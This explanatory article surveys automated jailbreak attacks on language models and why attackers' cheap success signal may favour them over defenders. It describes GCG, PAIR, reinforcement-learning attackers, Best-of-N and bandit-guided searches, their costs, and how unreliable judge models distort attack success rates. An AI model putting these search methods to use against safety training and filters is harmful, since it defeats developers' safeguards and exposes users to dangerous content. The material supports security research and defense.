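# Automated jailbreak attacks and defensive training: how the difference in feedback affects each side

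## What do attackers and defenders each have to do?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. People wrote the early ones by hand in a chat window. Since 2023, researchers have also built programs that search for jailbreaks by proposing an input, sending it to the model, checking the response and trying again. Developers respond by training their models on known jailbreaks and putting filters around the models, and they have automated parts of this work too. An attacker can find out in seconds whether an attempt worked, but a defender who has trained a model to resist known attacks still doesn't know how well it will resist new ones. One argument that automation favors attackers starts from this difference in feedback.

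### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model begins as a network that predicts the next piece of text, and at that stage it will continue a harmful document about as readily as a recipe. It learns to refuse in later training. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) outlines the usual sequence. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Next often comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such comparisons without first building a separate model of people's preferences.

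If the examples include harmful requests with refusals attached, the model learns a tendency to refuse. It contains no list of forbidden topics, so it has to generalize from the cases it saw. Giarrusso and colleagues describe two ways this fails, both found by earlier researchers. One is competing objectives, where the same training rewards a model for being helpful and for being harmless, and an input can set these against each other. The other is mismatched generalization, where an input is so unlike the safety training that the model doesn't refuse, although it still understands the request. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defenses used in combination, treats the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as the root of the whole problem.

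Refusing a blunt harmful request is therefore much easier than resisting a jailbreak. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who catalogued 116 attacks and 63 defenses, note that recent models often refuse plain harmful requests that older models would have answered, but can still be jailbroken. Many developers also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, so an attacker has to get past both the main model and the classifier.

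### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalize the definition in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research). The attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse and applies a transformation $\mathcal{T}$, such as a rewording or a fictional frame, to get a new prompt $P_{\text{j}} = \mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})$. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response to $P_{\text{j}}$ fulfills the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. *AISA* (2026), which proposes a defense, leaves out the transformation and defines a jailbreak as any user prompt that elicits harmful or policy-violating content.

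Prompt injection is often called jailbreaking, but it is a different attack. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize her email, and one of the messages contains hidden instructions to forward her files to a stranger. She has done nothing wrong, and the developer didn't train the model to refuse to forward files. The stranger has diverted the model from her task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak, which defeats the model designer's intent, from a prompt injection, which defeats the user's. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) was already complaining about the confusion in March 2024.

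Researchers still use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* follows the security organization OWASP in treating jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, while Mia and colleagues count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets around an explicit safety policy. Researchers nonetheless study the two together, because much the same search programs work for both.

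### What counts as success

Someone or something has to decide whether a response fulfills a harmful request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this the judge in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for stock phrases, or another language model. A language model used this way, called a judge model, reads the response and returns a yes-or-no verdict or a score. Xu and colleagues give the judge the response and the original harmful request but not the jailbreak prompt, because the jailbreak may have changed the request's wording too much for the judge to recognize the intent.

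The scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, show how a graded verdict works. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rates how specific it is ($s$) and how convincing ($c$), each from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the resulting score as

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

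A refusal scores 0. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, which is above the 0.5 threshold that Nguyen and colleagues set for a successful attack.

Any judge is a stand-in for what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "oracle", the verdict an expert would reach by correctly applying the developer's policy. Judges' verdicts can differ from it, sometimes badly.

Attack success rate (ASR) condenses many verdicts into one number, and researchers compute it in two ways that are easy to mix up. They report either the share of attempts that worked or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked. If an attacker tries each of ten requests ten times and succeeds once on each, the ASR is 10% counted by attempts and 100% counted by requests. Nguyen and colleagues write the version by requests as

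$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge passes at least one of up to } K \text{ responses to request } i\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of requests. This number climbs with $K$ even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt on a request independently works with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, 90 attempts bring that to about 60%.

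Nguyen and colleagues also saw the effect without any attack. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, 100 times each without changing the wording. A judge model following the StrongREJECT instructions found at least one success for half of the requests. The same judge had found none when these requests served as a baseline in the paper's main benchmark. Some of the 100 responses were incoherent or off topic, so the 50% figure is somewhat uncertain, but one refusal is clearly weak evidence that the model will still refuse on the hundredth try. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless ASR comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

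### One input that works, or every input failing

The attacker's and defender's tasks can each be stated in one line, where $M(x)$ is the model's response to input $x$ and $J(M(x), q) = 1$ if the judge finds that the response fulfills harmful request $q$.

- **Attacker:** for the request $q$ the attacker cares about, find *some* $x$ with $J(M(x), q) = 1$.
- **Defender:** make $J(M(x), q) = 0$ for *every* $x$ and every harmful $q$, while the model goes on answering harmless requests.

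An attacker who finds such an $x$ can stop searching, because the harmful response proves that the attack worked. Failed attempts use up some queries and time. How much information the attacker has to guide the search depends on their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box access, meaning the model's weights and gradients, from two grades of black-box access: seeing the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, or seeing only the finished text. Even an attacker who sees only the text can pass each response to a judge.

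The defender has more places to intervene. Xu and colleagues sort defenses into five types: filters on incoming prompts, safety instructions in the system prompt (text the developer puts before every conversation), further training of the model, interference with the model as it generates a response, and filters on the finished response. According to the threat model in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a study of the side effects of defenses, defenders usually control how they deploy the model and often have a dataset of prompts labeled safe or adversarial. The adversarial prompts in such a dataset can only be attacks that a person or program has already produced.

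A defended model has to answer harmless requests as well as resist jailbreaks, and these goals conflict. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes two systems that resist every jailbreak: a model that never outputs anything and a system that scrambles every character of every prompt. Nobody would use either. Mia and colleagues found that existing defenses can substantially increase refusals of harmless requests, reduce usefulness and slow the model down.

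How literally to take "every" is partly a choice. Nasr and colleagues take it strictly, as security researchers tend to. They assume an attacker who knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power, and they would not consider a defense secure if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day. A developer may settle for less, but the argument about automation uses the strict reading.

Attackers are often said to have the easier task because they need only one successful technique, while defenders face many possible attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, makes the point in almost these terms. Xu and colleagues offer it as part of the reason why published attacks outnumber published defenses. (The literature search by Mia and colleagues found 271 candidate works on attacks and 88 on defenses.) This asymmetry is in what each side has to achieve, and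 it would exist even if attackers had to wait a month to find out whether each attempt had worked. The argument about automation adds that the two sides also differ in how quickly and fully they can learn whether they have succeeded.

### The argument in four claims

The argument runs as follows.

1. Attackers can check a jailbreak's success cheaply, attempt by attempt.
2. Automation advances fastest where people or machines can check results cheaply.
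3. A defense's success is a claim about all future attacks, which no finite test can confirm.
4. So automation helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

The first three claims come from different people, writing for different purposes. The fourth is an inference from them.

Claim 1 is close to what attack researchers write. *Claudini* (2026) had AI coding agents repeatedly improve attack algorithms, with a fixed score to beat. It concludes that evaluating robustness "admits a natural hill-climbing formulation", meaning that an agent can change something, measure the score, and keep the change if the score improved. The score measured how unlikely the model was to output a target text chosen by the attacker. This takes even less compute than a judge's verdict but is a less direct measure of whether the attack worked. Xu and colleagues likewise say that attacks using a model's probabilities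 or gradients are popular because that feedback is so informative.

**Claim 2** comes from writers who were not discussing jailbreaks. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
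- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the check tracks real quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI can now learn to do. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted in November, he says a system needs an environment where it can start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the kinds of safety research that experiments or formal methods can evaluate.

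Extending claim 2 to jailbreaks is an inference, though a seemingly easy one. An attacker can open a fresh conversation at will, run thousands of attempts and have a judge model score each. It is much less obvious that the score tracks real harm closely enough, which is Wei's fourth property. Machine learning normally worries about solutions that work only on the problem used to find them, but Wei notes in passing that this worry disappears when someone wants to solve only that problem. That is true of an attacker who wants one harmful response, but never of a defender.

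Nasr and colleagues directly support **Claim 3**. They write that empirical evaluations "cannot prove that a defense is robust" and can at best fail to show that it is broken, because attackers can invent new methods, so real attacks will fall outside the set the defender tested. They also broke most of twelve published defenses with success rates above 90%, where most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

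The formula for repeated attempts shows that defense is hard even if attackers invent nothing new. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, a defender who runs 1,000 attempts will see no successes about 37% of the time, yet an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts of the same kind will almost certainly succeed. This calculation favors the defender because it assumes the attacker draws from the same pool of attacks as the test did. Wei gives a similar example about diets, where anyone can propose a new one in a sentence but finding out whether it benefits the general population takes years.

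The cited papers don't go as far as **Claim 4**. *Claudini* asks how the closing gap between offensive and defensive automation will shift the balance between the two sides, but leaves the question open. Xu and colleagues argue that attacks are inherently easier to devise, but they use this to explain why researchers have published more of them and don't predict what automation will do.

### Both sides have the judge

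An automated judge can give defenders a success signal as quickly as it gives attackers one, and with as little compute. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses a judge model's scores to train a language model to write attacks. As future work, the paper proposes holding the attacking model fixed and rewarding the target model whenever the judge finds that an attack failed. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) already uses one evaluator to reward both an attacking model and a defending model.

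The argument has to depend on what each side can learn from a verdict. If the judge marks a response harmful, the attacker is done. The defender has found one hole and can train on it, but doesn't know how many others there are. If the judge marks the response harmless, the attacker has used up one query. When the verdict is a score, the attacker may also have gained a hint about where to search next. The defender knows that this input fails as an attack, but has to guess about similar inputs.

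A "harmless" verdict doesn't by itself show that the defense worked, since a model that refuses everything would get the same verdict. The defender also has to check that the model still answers harmless requests.

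## How does a success signal let a machine search for jailbreaks?

Automated jailbreak attacks differ widely in their details, but nearly all run the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues split into four steps. A program proposes one or more candidate inputs, scores each by how the target model reacts, selects the most promising, and updates whatever will produce the next batch, then repeats the process.

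The score is the attacker's success signal. It can be a number calculated from the target's internal probabilities, a judge model's rating, or a yes or no. The attacker needs only a score for every candidate, easy enough to obtain that the search can run for hundreds or thousands of rounds. It doesn't need to understand why the target refuses. Nasr and colleagues describe three automated versions of this loop (gradient search, search guided by a language model, and reinforcement learning) and a fourth in which people probe the system by hand.

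### Following the gradient of a loss

An attacker with white-box access can get a useful signal from a model that is still refusing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* with an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), after earlier automatic searches had mostly failed. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds extra tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The program searches for tokens that make a chosen target text as likely as possible.

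If the whole input is the token sequence $x_{1:n}$ and the target text is the $H$ tokens $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$, the token-forcing loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\big) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}\big).$$

The target text is only the opening of a compliant reply, because Zou and colleagues expect that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. They give two reasons for not using a complete harmful answer. A request has many possible answers, and the model may give another one a higher probability than the one the attacker wrote. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted added text that works for many.

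Suppose a target opening has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.1. The loss is 23.0, and the chance that the model writes the opening is one in ten billion. If the search raises each probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 6.9, but the chance is still only about one in a thousand. Someone reading the replies would see refusals before and after, while the program can measure its progress by the drop in loss.

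GCG also uses the gradient, which estimates how much swapping each token would change the loss, to shortlist promising swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample of them to get exact losses and keeps the best one. The usual settings of 512 candidates a step for 500 steps require 256,000 runs of the model for one harmful request. Each run is short because the program only reads off probabilities, without generating a reply.

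On Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, GCG produced the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases, while the best earlier optimizer did so in 25. Text optimized on open models also worked on some commercial models that Zou and colleagues could only query, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1% on Claude. An attacker without white-box access can therefore sometimes use the signal from another model, though not reliably.

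Gradient search has not become the standard method. Nasr and colleagues called it unreliable in 2025 because small changes in wording can shift a model's behavior in large and unpredictable ways. They recommend searching in ordinary text instead. They used gradient search against only one of the twelve defenses they tested, a protective system prompt, where it reached a 96% attack success rate and reinforcement learning reached 98%. The loss is still used, most recently as the score that AI agents try to beat when they write attack algorithms.

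### Letting a language model write the next attempt

An attacker with black-box access can't compute a gradient, so it needs another way to decide how to change a prompt. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) used a second language model for this in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. In their method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. After a 0, the program passes the prompt, reply and score back to the attacker model, which writes a revised prompt. PAIR needs only the target's text replies.

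The judge returns only a yes or no, but the attacker model also sees the target's reply. It can revise its prompt differently depending on whether the target refused, gave a vague partial answer or misread the request.

PAIR needed far fewer queries than GCG. Its successful runs against Vicuna took 10 queries on average, and it jailbroke that model on 88 of 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 48 with GPT-4, 4 with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. Feedback seems to have contributed less to this than PAIR's design implies, and much of the method's strength came from making many different and fairly good first guesses. Chao and colleagues found that successes were most likely on the first or second query of a conversation, with diminishing returns after that. Beyond 50 rounds the results got worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. The team settled on 30 parallel conversations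 of at most three rounds each.

Later search methods reuse more information from each round. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues keeps a database of promising candidates. A critic model gives each new candidate a score and written comments, and another model uses this feedback to write variations. When they attacked filters that detect prompt injections, they also fed the filter's own confidence score back into the search, which a deployed filter need not reveal. The attack success rate was above 90% against three of the four filters and 71% against the fourth.

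Attacks on AI agents, which use tools as well as answering questions, can succeed just as quickly. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker typically needed two to five rounds per successful attack against agents doing customer-management tasks.

People, at least collectively, are still better than search programs at finding jailbreaks. On a selected subset of defenses and scenarios, the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 entrants in a competition together succeeded on all of them. The people got slower feedback and could try far fewer inputs, so fast scoring doesn't fully make up for human skill.

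### Training the attacker on the score

In search, the attacker model's weights stay fixed, and its attempts improve only because it reads the record of earlier ones. Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward to adjust the attacker model's weights, which makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

In the version by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker model gets five attempts per session and sees the target's reply and a score after each. The best of the five counts as the session's result. The program runs 32 sessions for each sample, which makes 160 scored replies, and then updates the attacker's weights to favor the behavior in the higher-scoring sessions. The scoring function varies by defense.

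This approach needs only black-box access to the target, but the attacker must have a model whose weights they can train. Nasr and colleagues used one with no safety training, which avoids the problem of the attacker model refusing to write attacks. Each trial takes computation to write an attempt, generate a reply and score it, and training the attacker model takes more. What the model learns stays in its weights and may help with the next request.

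A yes-or-no signal can also fail to guide reinforcement learning. If the target refuses every attempt in all 32 sessions, every session gets a reward of 0, so the update has no basis for favoring one session over another.

### Repeating without learning

At the other extreme, an attacker can drop the update step and keep trying. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a program that makes random surface changes to a harmful request, checks each reply with a judge model, and stops at the first success or after $N$ attempts. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once in plain words worked 0.6% of the time. With 100 varied attempts per request, the ASR was 41%. With 10,000, it was 78%, and GPT-4o reached 89%. Hughes and colleagues reviewed the flagged replies by hand, so judge errors accumulating over thousands of attempts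 can't fully explain the rise.

The formula for repeated attempts explains why persistence works so well. Suppose a defense stops 99% of attempts, and an attacker makes 500 independent ones. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

Real attempts are not independent in this way, and the formula can be far off. Hughes and colleagues found that 41% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. If every request had the same chance of success on every attempt, the 41% figure would imply a rate of about 0.5% per attempt, and practically every request would have succeeded within 10,000 attempts.

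Some requests are much harder than others, so the average success rate per attempt can overstate how many requests repeated attempts will break. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half, for an average of 1%. Then 500 attempts per request will break about 50% of the requests, not the 99.3% expected if every request had a 1% success rate. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of Best-of-N, treats the success rate as varying from prompt to prompt.

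This variation also shapes how ASR grows with the number of attempts, $N$. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, and used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the final ASR with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* disputes that the growth follows a clean power law, but agrees that averaging over requests with different success rates can produce a curve of roughly that shape. If the curve holds beyond the attempts already made, a defender could use it to estimate the ASR an attacker with a larger budget would reach.

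If a target always gives the same reply to the same input, 500 identical attempts amount to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that an $N$-attempt success rate is meaningful only if the attempts really differ, and recommends reporting how many distinct responses they drew. Hughes and colleagues found that 500 varied attempts on GPT-4o had 22 times the success rate of 500 identical ones, though the ratio was only 3.5 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chance still plays a large part, since inputs that had already succeeded worked only about 20% of the time when they resent them.

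Outside the laboratory, attackers and providers can both change the odds during a run. An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on the 400th attempt than on the first, but a provider that suspends accounts after repeated refusals may end the run before the attacker gets that far.

### Why graded signals are worth more

An attacker can manage with yes-or-no verdicts if one attempt in a hundred works, but if only one in a hundred thousand works, hints about which failed attempts came closer help enormously.

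Suppose an attack consists of five choices with ten options each, and only one of the $10^5 = 100{,}000$ combinations works. With an all-or-nothing signal, each failure rules out one combination, so the search takes about 50,000 trials on average and at most 100,000. If the signal shows whether each choice is right, the attacker can work on one choice at a time, using at most ten trials for each and 50 in all. Adding a sixth choice raises the maximum to a million trials with the all-or-nothing signal, but only to 60 with the more detailed one.

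The token-forcing loss comes closest to this kind of feedback because it shows improvement long before any reply changes. A judge's numerical rating and a filter's confidence score also measure partial progress, but more coarsely.

The example overstates the advantage in two ways. Usually many different inputs work, which is why Best-of-N can succeed. Choices also interact, so a change that helps in one wording can hurt in another, and a search that always follows the score can get stuck where no available change improves it. The score can also be wrong if the judge makes a mistake. Even so, the number of attempts an all-or-nothing search needs grows exponentially with the number of things that have to be right, and only a graded signal avoids that.

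### Making a graded signal out of yes-or-no verdicts

An attacker who gets only yes or no can get a more graded signal by pooling the results of similar attempts. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, did this with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, balancing those that have worked so far against those it has hardly tried.

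WildTeaming randomly combines items from a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics, and an attacker model turns each combination into an attempt. Combining one request with two tactics already gives more than 8 trillion possibilities. Zymet and colleagues later used the same collection but added a tiny neural network of about 2,200 weights to choose the combinations. In each trial, the network scores 500 random combinations by how likely they seem to succeed, with some randomness to encourage exploration. The attacker model writes an attempt from the top-scoring combination, the target replies, and a safeguard classifier judges the result. The network then trains on that verdict. Because it represents requests and tactics by their meaning, one success also raises its estimate for similar combinations. The program never reuses a successful combination,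 so the network has to generalize to keep finding new ones.

Both systems used the same attacker model, judge and ingredients, so the comparison isolates the value of learning from the signal fairly well. The table gives the share of 10,000 attempts that the judge classified as successful.

| Target model | Random combination | Bandit set to explore | Bandit set to exploit successes |
|---|---|---|---|
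| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Only the exploiting version more than doubled the random baseline's success rate, reaching five times the baseline on Llama-3-70B. It did so partly by choosing easier requests. Its 4,500 successes on that model covered 1,052 distinct harmful requests, about 22% more than the 864 that random combination covered with 876 successes. The exploring version covered 1,321, so it found more of the model's weaknesses despite a much lower success rate. An attacker who wants one particular answer can't switch to an easier request, so the ratios in the table overstate how much the bandit would help them.

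A second experiment addresses that objection by fixing the request and letting the bandit choose only the tactic. After 10,000 training trials, it jailbroke Llama-3-70B on 93.4% of HarmBench requests and Mistral-7B on all of them. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, a news article on the work, reports that the test allowed up to 150 attempts per request and that nobody has tried the method on closed commercial models. The number of attempts matters a lot because, if attempts were independent, a success rate of just under 2% each would be enough to reach 93%.

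Training the bandit on one model also helped it attack another. After training only on Mistral-7B, the exploiting version succeeded in 25.4% of its attempts on Llama-3-70B, compared with 8.8% for random combination. Training on Llama-3-70B gave 45.0%, so some of the benefit was specific to the model.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) used bandits for the simpler task of choosing among ready-made jailbreaks, and averaged the results over 15 target models. After the researchers removed all but the ten weakest jailbreaks, three of the bandit methods still reached an ASR of about 50% using only yes-or-no feedback, compared with about 20% for picking at random.

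### What an attempt costs

AI agents can now set up and run these searches themselves. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that takes a goal in plain language, picks attack methods, runs them and scores the results. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks comprising 7,727 trials against Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, aimed at 68 harmful or biased outputs, and the operator wrote no code. The agent's three search methods averaged 8.6, 9.4 and 25.4 trials per goal.

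The reported attack success rate of 85% seems to include attacks that the same analysis counted as refusals. Of the 674 attacks, 401 (59.5%) ended in full jailbreaks, 20 in partial compliance and 253 in refusals. The 85% matches the 573 attacks that the system logged as "findings", 152 of which had only low severity. The other 421 findings equal the full and partial jailbreaks combined, which suggests that the 152 were refusals. The same language model wrote the attacks and judged them.

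Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier systems. Nobody has formally compared the agent with expert testers, and a full assessment takes days. The three hours are still good evidence of throughput, whatever the true success rate.

The costs below are for different targets and units of work, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

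| Search | Target | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, as run by Chao and colleagues | Vicuna | about 256,000 queries and 1.8 GPU-hours per request | 56% of requests |
| PAIR (Chao and colleagues) | Vicuna | 34 seconds and $0.026 per success | 88% of requests |
| Best-of-N (Hughes and colleagues) | GPT-4o | $9 for a run with up to 100 attempts per request | 50% of requests |
| Exploiting bandit (Zymet and colleagues) | Llama-3-70B | 100–120 GPU-hours for 10,000 attempts | 45% of attempts |
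| Dreadnode agent (Dheekonda and colleagues) | Llama Scout | about 3 hours for 7,727 trials | 59.5% of attacks fully successful |

The bandit used about 40 seconds of GPU time per attempt and between 80 and 96 seconds per success. Random combination, which doesn't learn from the verdicts, took about as long to run but succeeded far less often, so it used roughly six to eight minutes of GPU time per success.

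Getting the verdict used little of that compute. In the Llama-3-70B runs, Zymet and colleagues ran the judge on one of ten GPUs. The attacker model, which wrote the attempts, and the target, which replied to them, used four each, and the bandit used the last one.

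## How far can the judge's verdict be trusted?

A search program selects for whatever raises its score, including the judge's mistakes. The argument that automation favors attackers assumes they can check their results correctly and with little effort. Checking does take little effort, but its accuracy depends on whether the attacker wants to know if the model began to comply, if the reply looks harmful, or if the reply is accurate enough to help someone do harm.

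The token-forcing loss takes the least compute of the signals, but it measures only whether the model begins to comply. A judge model assesses whether the reply looks harmful, which takes somewhat more compute. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated multi-turn attack in which the judge used 4,380 of the roughly 53,200 tokens per conversation, or about 8%.

Assessing the quality of a harmful answer takes an expert, and sometimes an experiment that would itself be dangerous or illegal. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) add in *The Jailbreak Tax* that even an expert needs to know what the model would have answered without its safety training to tell how much the jailbreak degraded the answer. A judge model may lack the necessary expertise.

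### Measuring a judge against people

Rahman and colleagues checked their judge on 300 randomly drawn conversations. They discarded 21 with a broken format, and two doctoral students in cybersecurity labeled the other 279. Their agreement on whether a response broke the rules was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The students settled their disagreements by discussion.

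The team compared three judge models with these labels using the F1 score, which is high only if most of the responses a judge flags are harmful and it flags most of the harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B scored 86%, GPT-4o mini 66% and Qwen3-8B 62%. These are the counts for the best of them:

| | People found no violation | People found a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found no violation | 142 | 18 |
| Judge found a violation | 15 | 104 |

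The judge's false positive rate $\alpha$ is 15 out of 157, or about 0.10. Its false negative rate $\beta$, the share of harmful responses it misses, is 18 out of 122, or about 0.15. Rahman and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.12$ and $\beta = 0.15$ in their analysis to allow for sampling error.

These rates make it possible to correct an observed ASR. The judge flags a share $1-\beta$ of the real successes and a share $\alpha$ of everything else, so

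$$\text{ASR}_{\text{observed}} = (1-\beta)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{true}} + \alpha\,(1-\text{ASR}_{\text{true}}),
\qquad
\text{ASR}_{\text{true}} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{observed}} - \alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

An observed ASR of 30% corrects to $(0.30 - 0.12)/(1 - 0.12 - 0.15)$, or about 25%. With these rates, false positives and false negatives cancel at an ASR of about 44%. The observed ASR is too high below that point and too low above it.

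Rahman and colleagues used the formula to correct their observed ASR of 0.706 to about 0.70, but the formula, correctly applied, gives 0.80. Even 0.80 is uncertain, because they measured the error rates for violations of any severity but counted only severe violations as successful attacks.

The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every set of responses. With a false positive rate of 12%, it would correct an observed ASR of 5% to a negative number, which is impossible, so the false positive rate in that case must be lower. Several audits in 2026 show how much a judge's error rates depend on the responses it reads.

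### The same responses, very different success rates

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judge models the same instructions and the same 900 responses from Qwen2.5-7B. Each judge labeled every response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labeled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across judges.

One judge, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled none of the 900 responses from a second model, Gemma 3 12B, as compliance. It still agreed with the study's reference judge 78% of the time. However, the reference judge labeled about 72% of the responses as refusals, so a judge that called every response a refusal would have agreed nearly as often. The small judges tended to label harmful answers as evasions when the answers were framed as fiction or history. Counting how often a judge uses each label reveals this problem without human labeling.

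In a sample of the Qwen responses, weighted to represent all 900, human labelers counted 27.1% as compliance and the reference judge counted 16.5%. The sample was small, equivalent to about 59 responses after weighting, and the labelers disagreed on borderline cases. Dropping the three worst judges cut the ratio between the highest and lowest compliance rates across judges from about 25 to 2. Using a better judge therefore removes much of the disagreement, but the remaining twofold difference is still larger than many of the improvements that attack papers report.

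Other comparisons give a mixed picture:

- *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found close totals on 300 responses in ten languages. People called 136 unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. Matching totals can hide disagreement about individual responses, though.
- *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately oversampled responses on which judges disagreed. Two raters still considered 108 of 240 ambiguous after discussing them. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier from Meta, 102 times, or about 78% and 77%.
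- *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges differed by about 30% in the ASR they gave for the same attacks on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

The audit with the worst results is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models. On a balanced subset, the four judges it tested had an average accuracy of 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), barely better than guessing. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

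The "coin flip" in the title describes the judges' performance on a pool of difficult responses. To save labeling effort, the researchers labeled only responses that another judge, based on StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The result is therefore compatible with an F1 of 86% on a more ordinary mixture. However, an attacker who searches until a judge flags a response as harmful ends up with the same kind of difficult responses.

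### Searching collects the judge's mistakes

Suppose a search produces 10,000 responses, of which 1% are truly harmful, and the judge has the error rates that Rahman and colleagues used. The judge flags 85 of the 100 harmful responses. It also flags 12% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 1,188. Only 85 of the 1,273 flagged responses, about 7%, are real successes. The figure changes greatly with the share of responses that are truly harmful:

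| Truly harmful share of responses | Real successes among flagged responses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

An attacker can therefore mostly believe the judge when the target is weak, but a flag is less likely to be correct as the target's defense improves. Against a strong model, nearly every reported success could be an error.

The table is probably too pessimistic about long searches, because most failed attempts end in a plain refusal and judges rarely mistake those for compliance. With a 12% false positive rate, the baseline run by Nguyen and colleagues would very probably have recorded at least one success on its 50 plain requests, but it recorded none. But judges do make mistakes on responses that are incoherent, off topic or half compliant, and a long search with random variations produces plenty of these.

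*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the effect in Best-of-N. In one comparison on Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest once each ASR was multiplied by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. That correction is a little harsh because it assumes one flagged response per request, and an attacker may collect several. For this reason, the paper recommends gathering several flagged responses per request.

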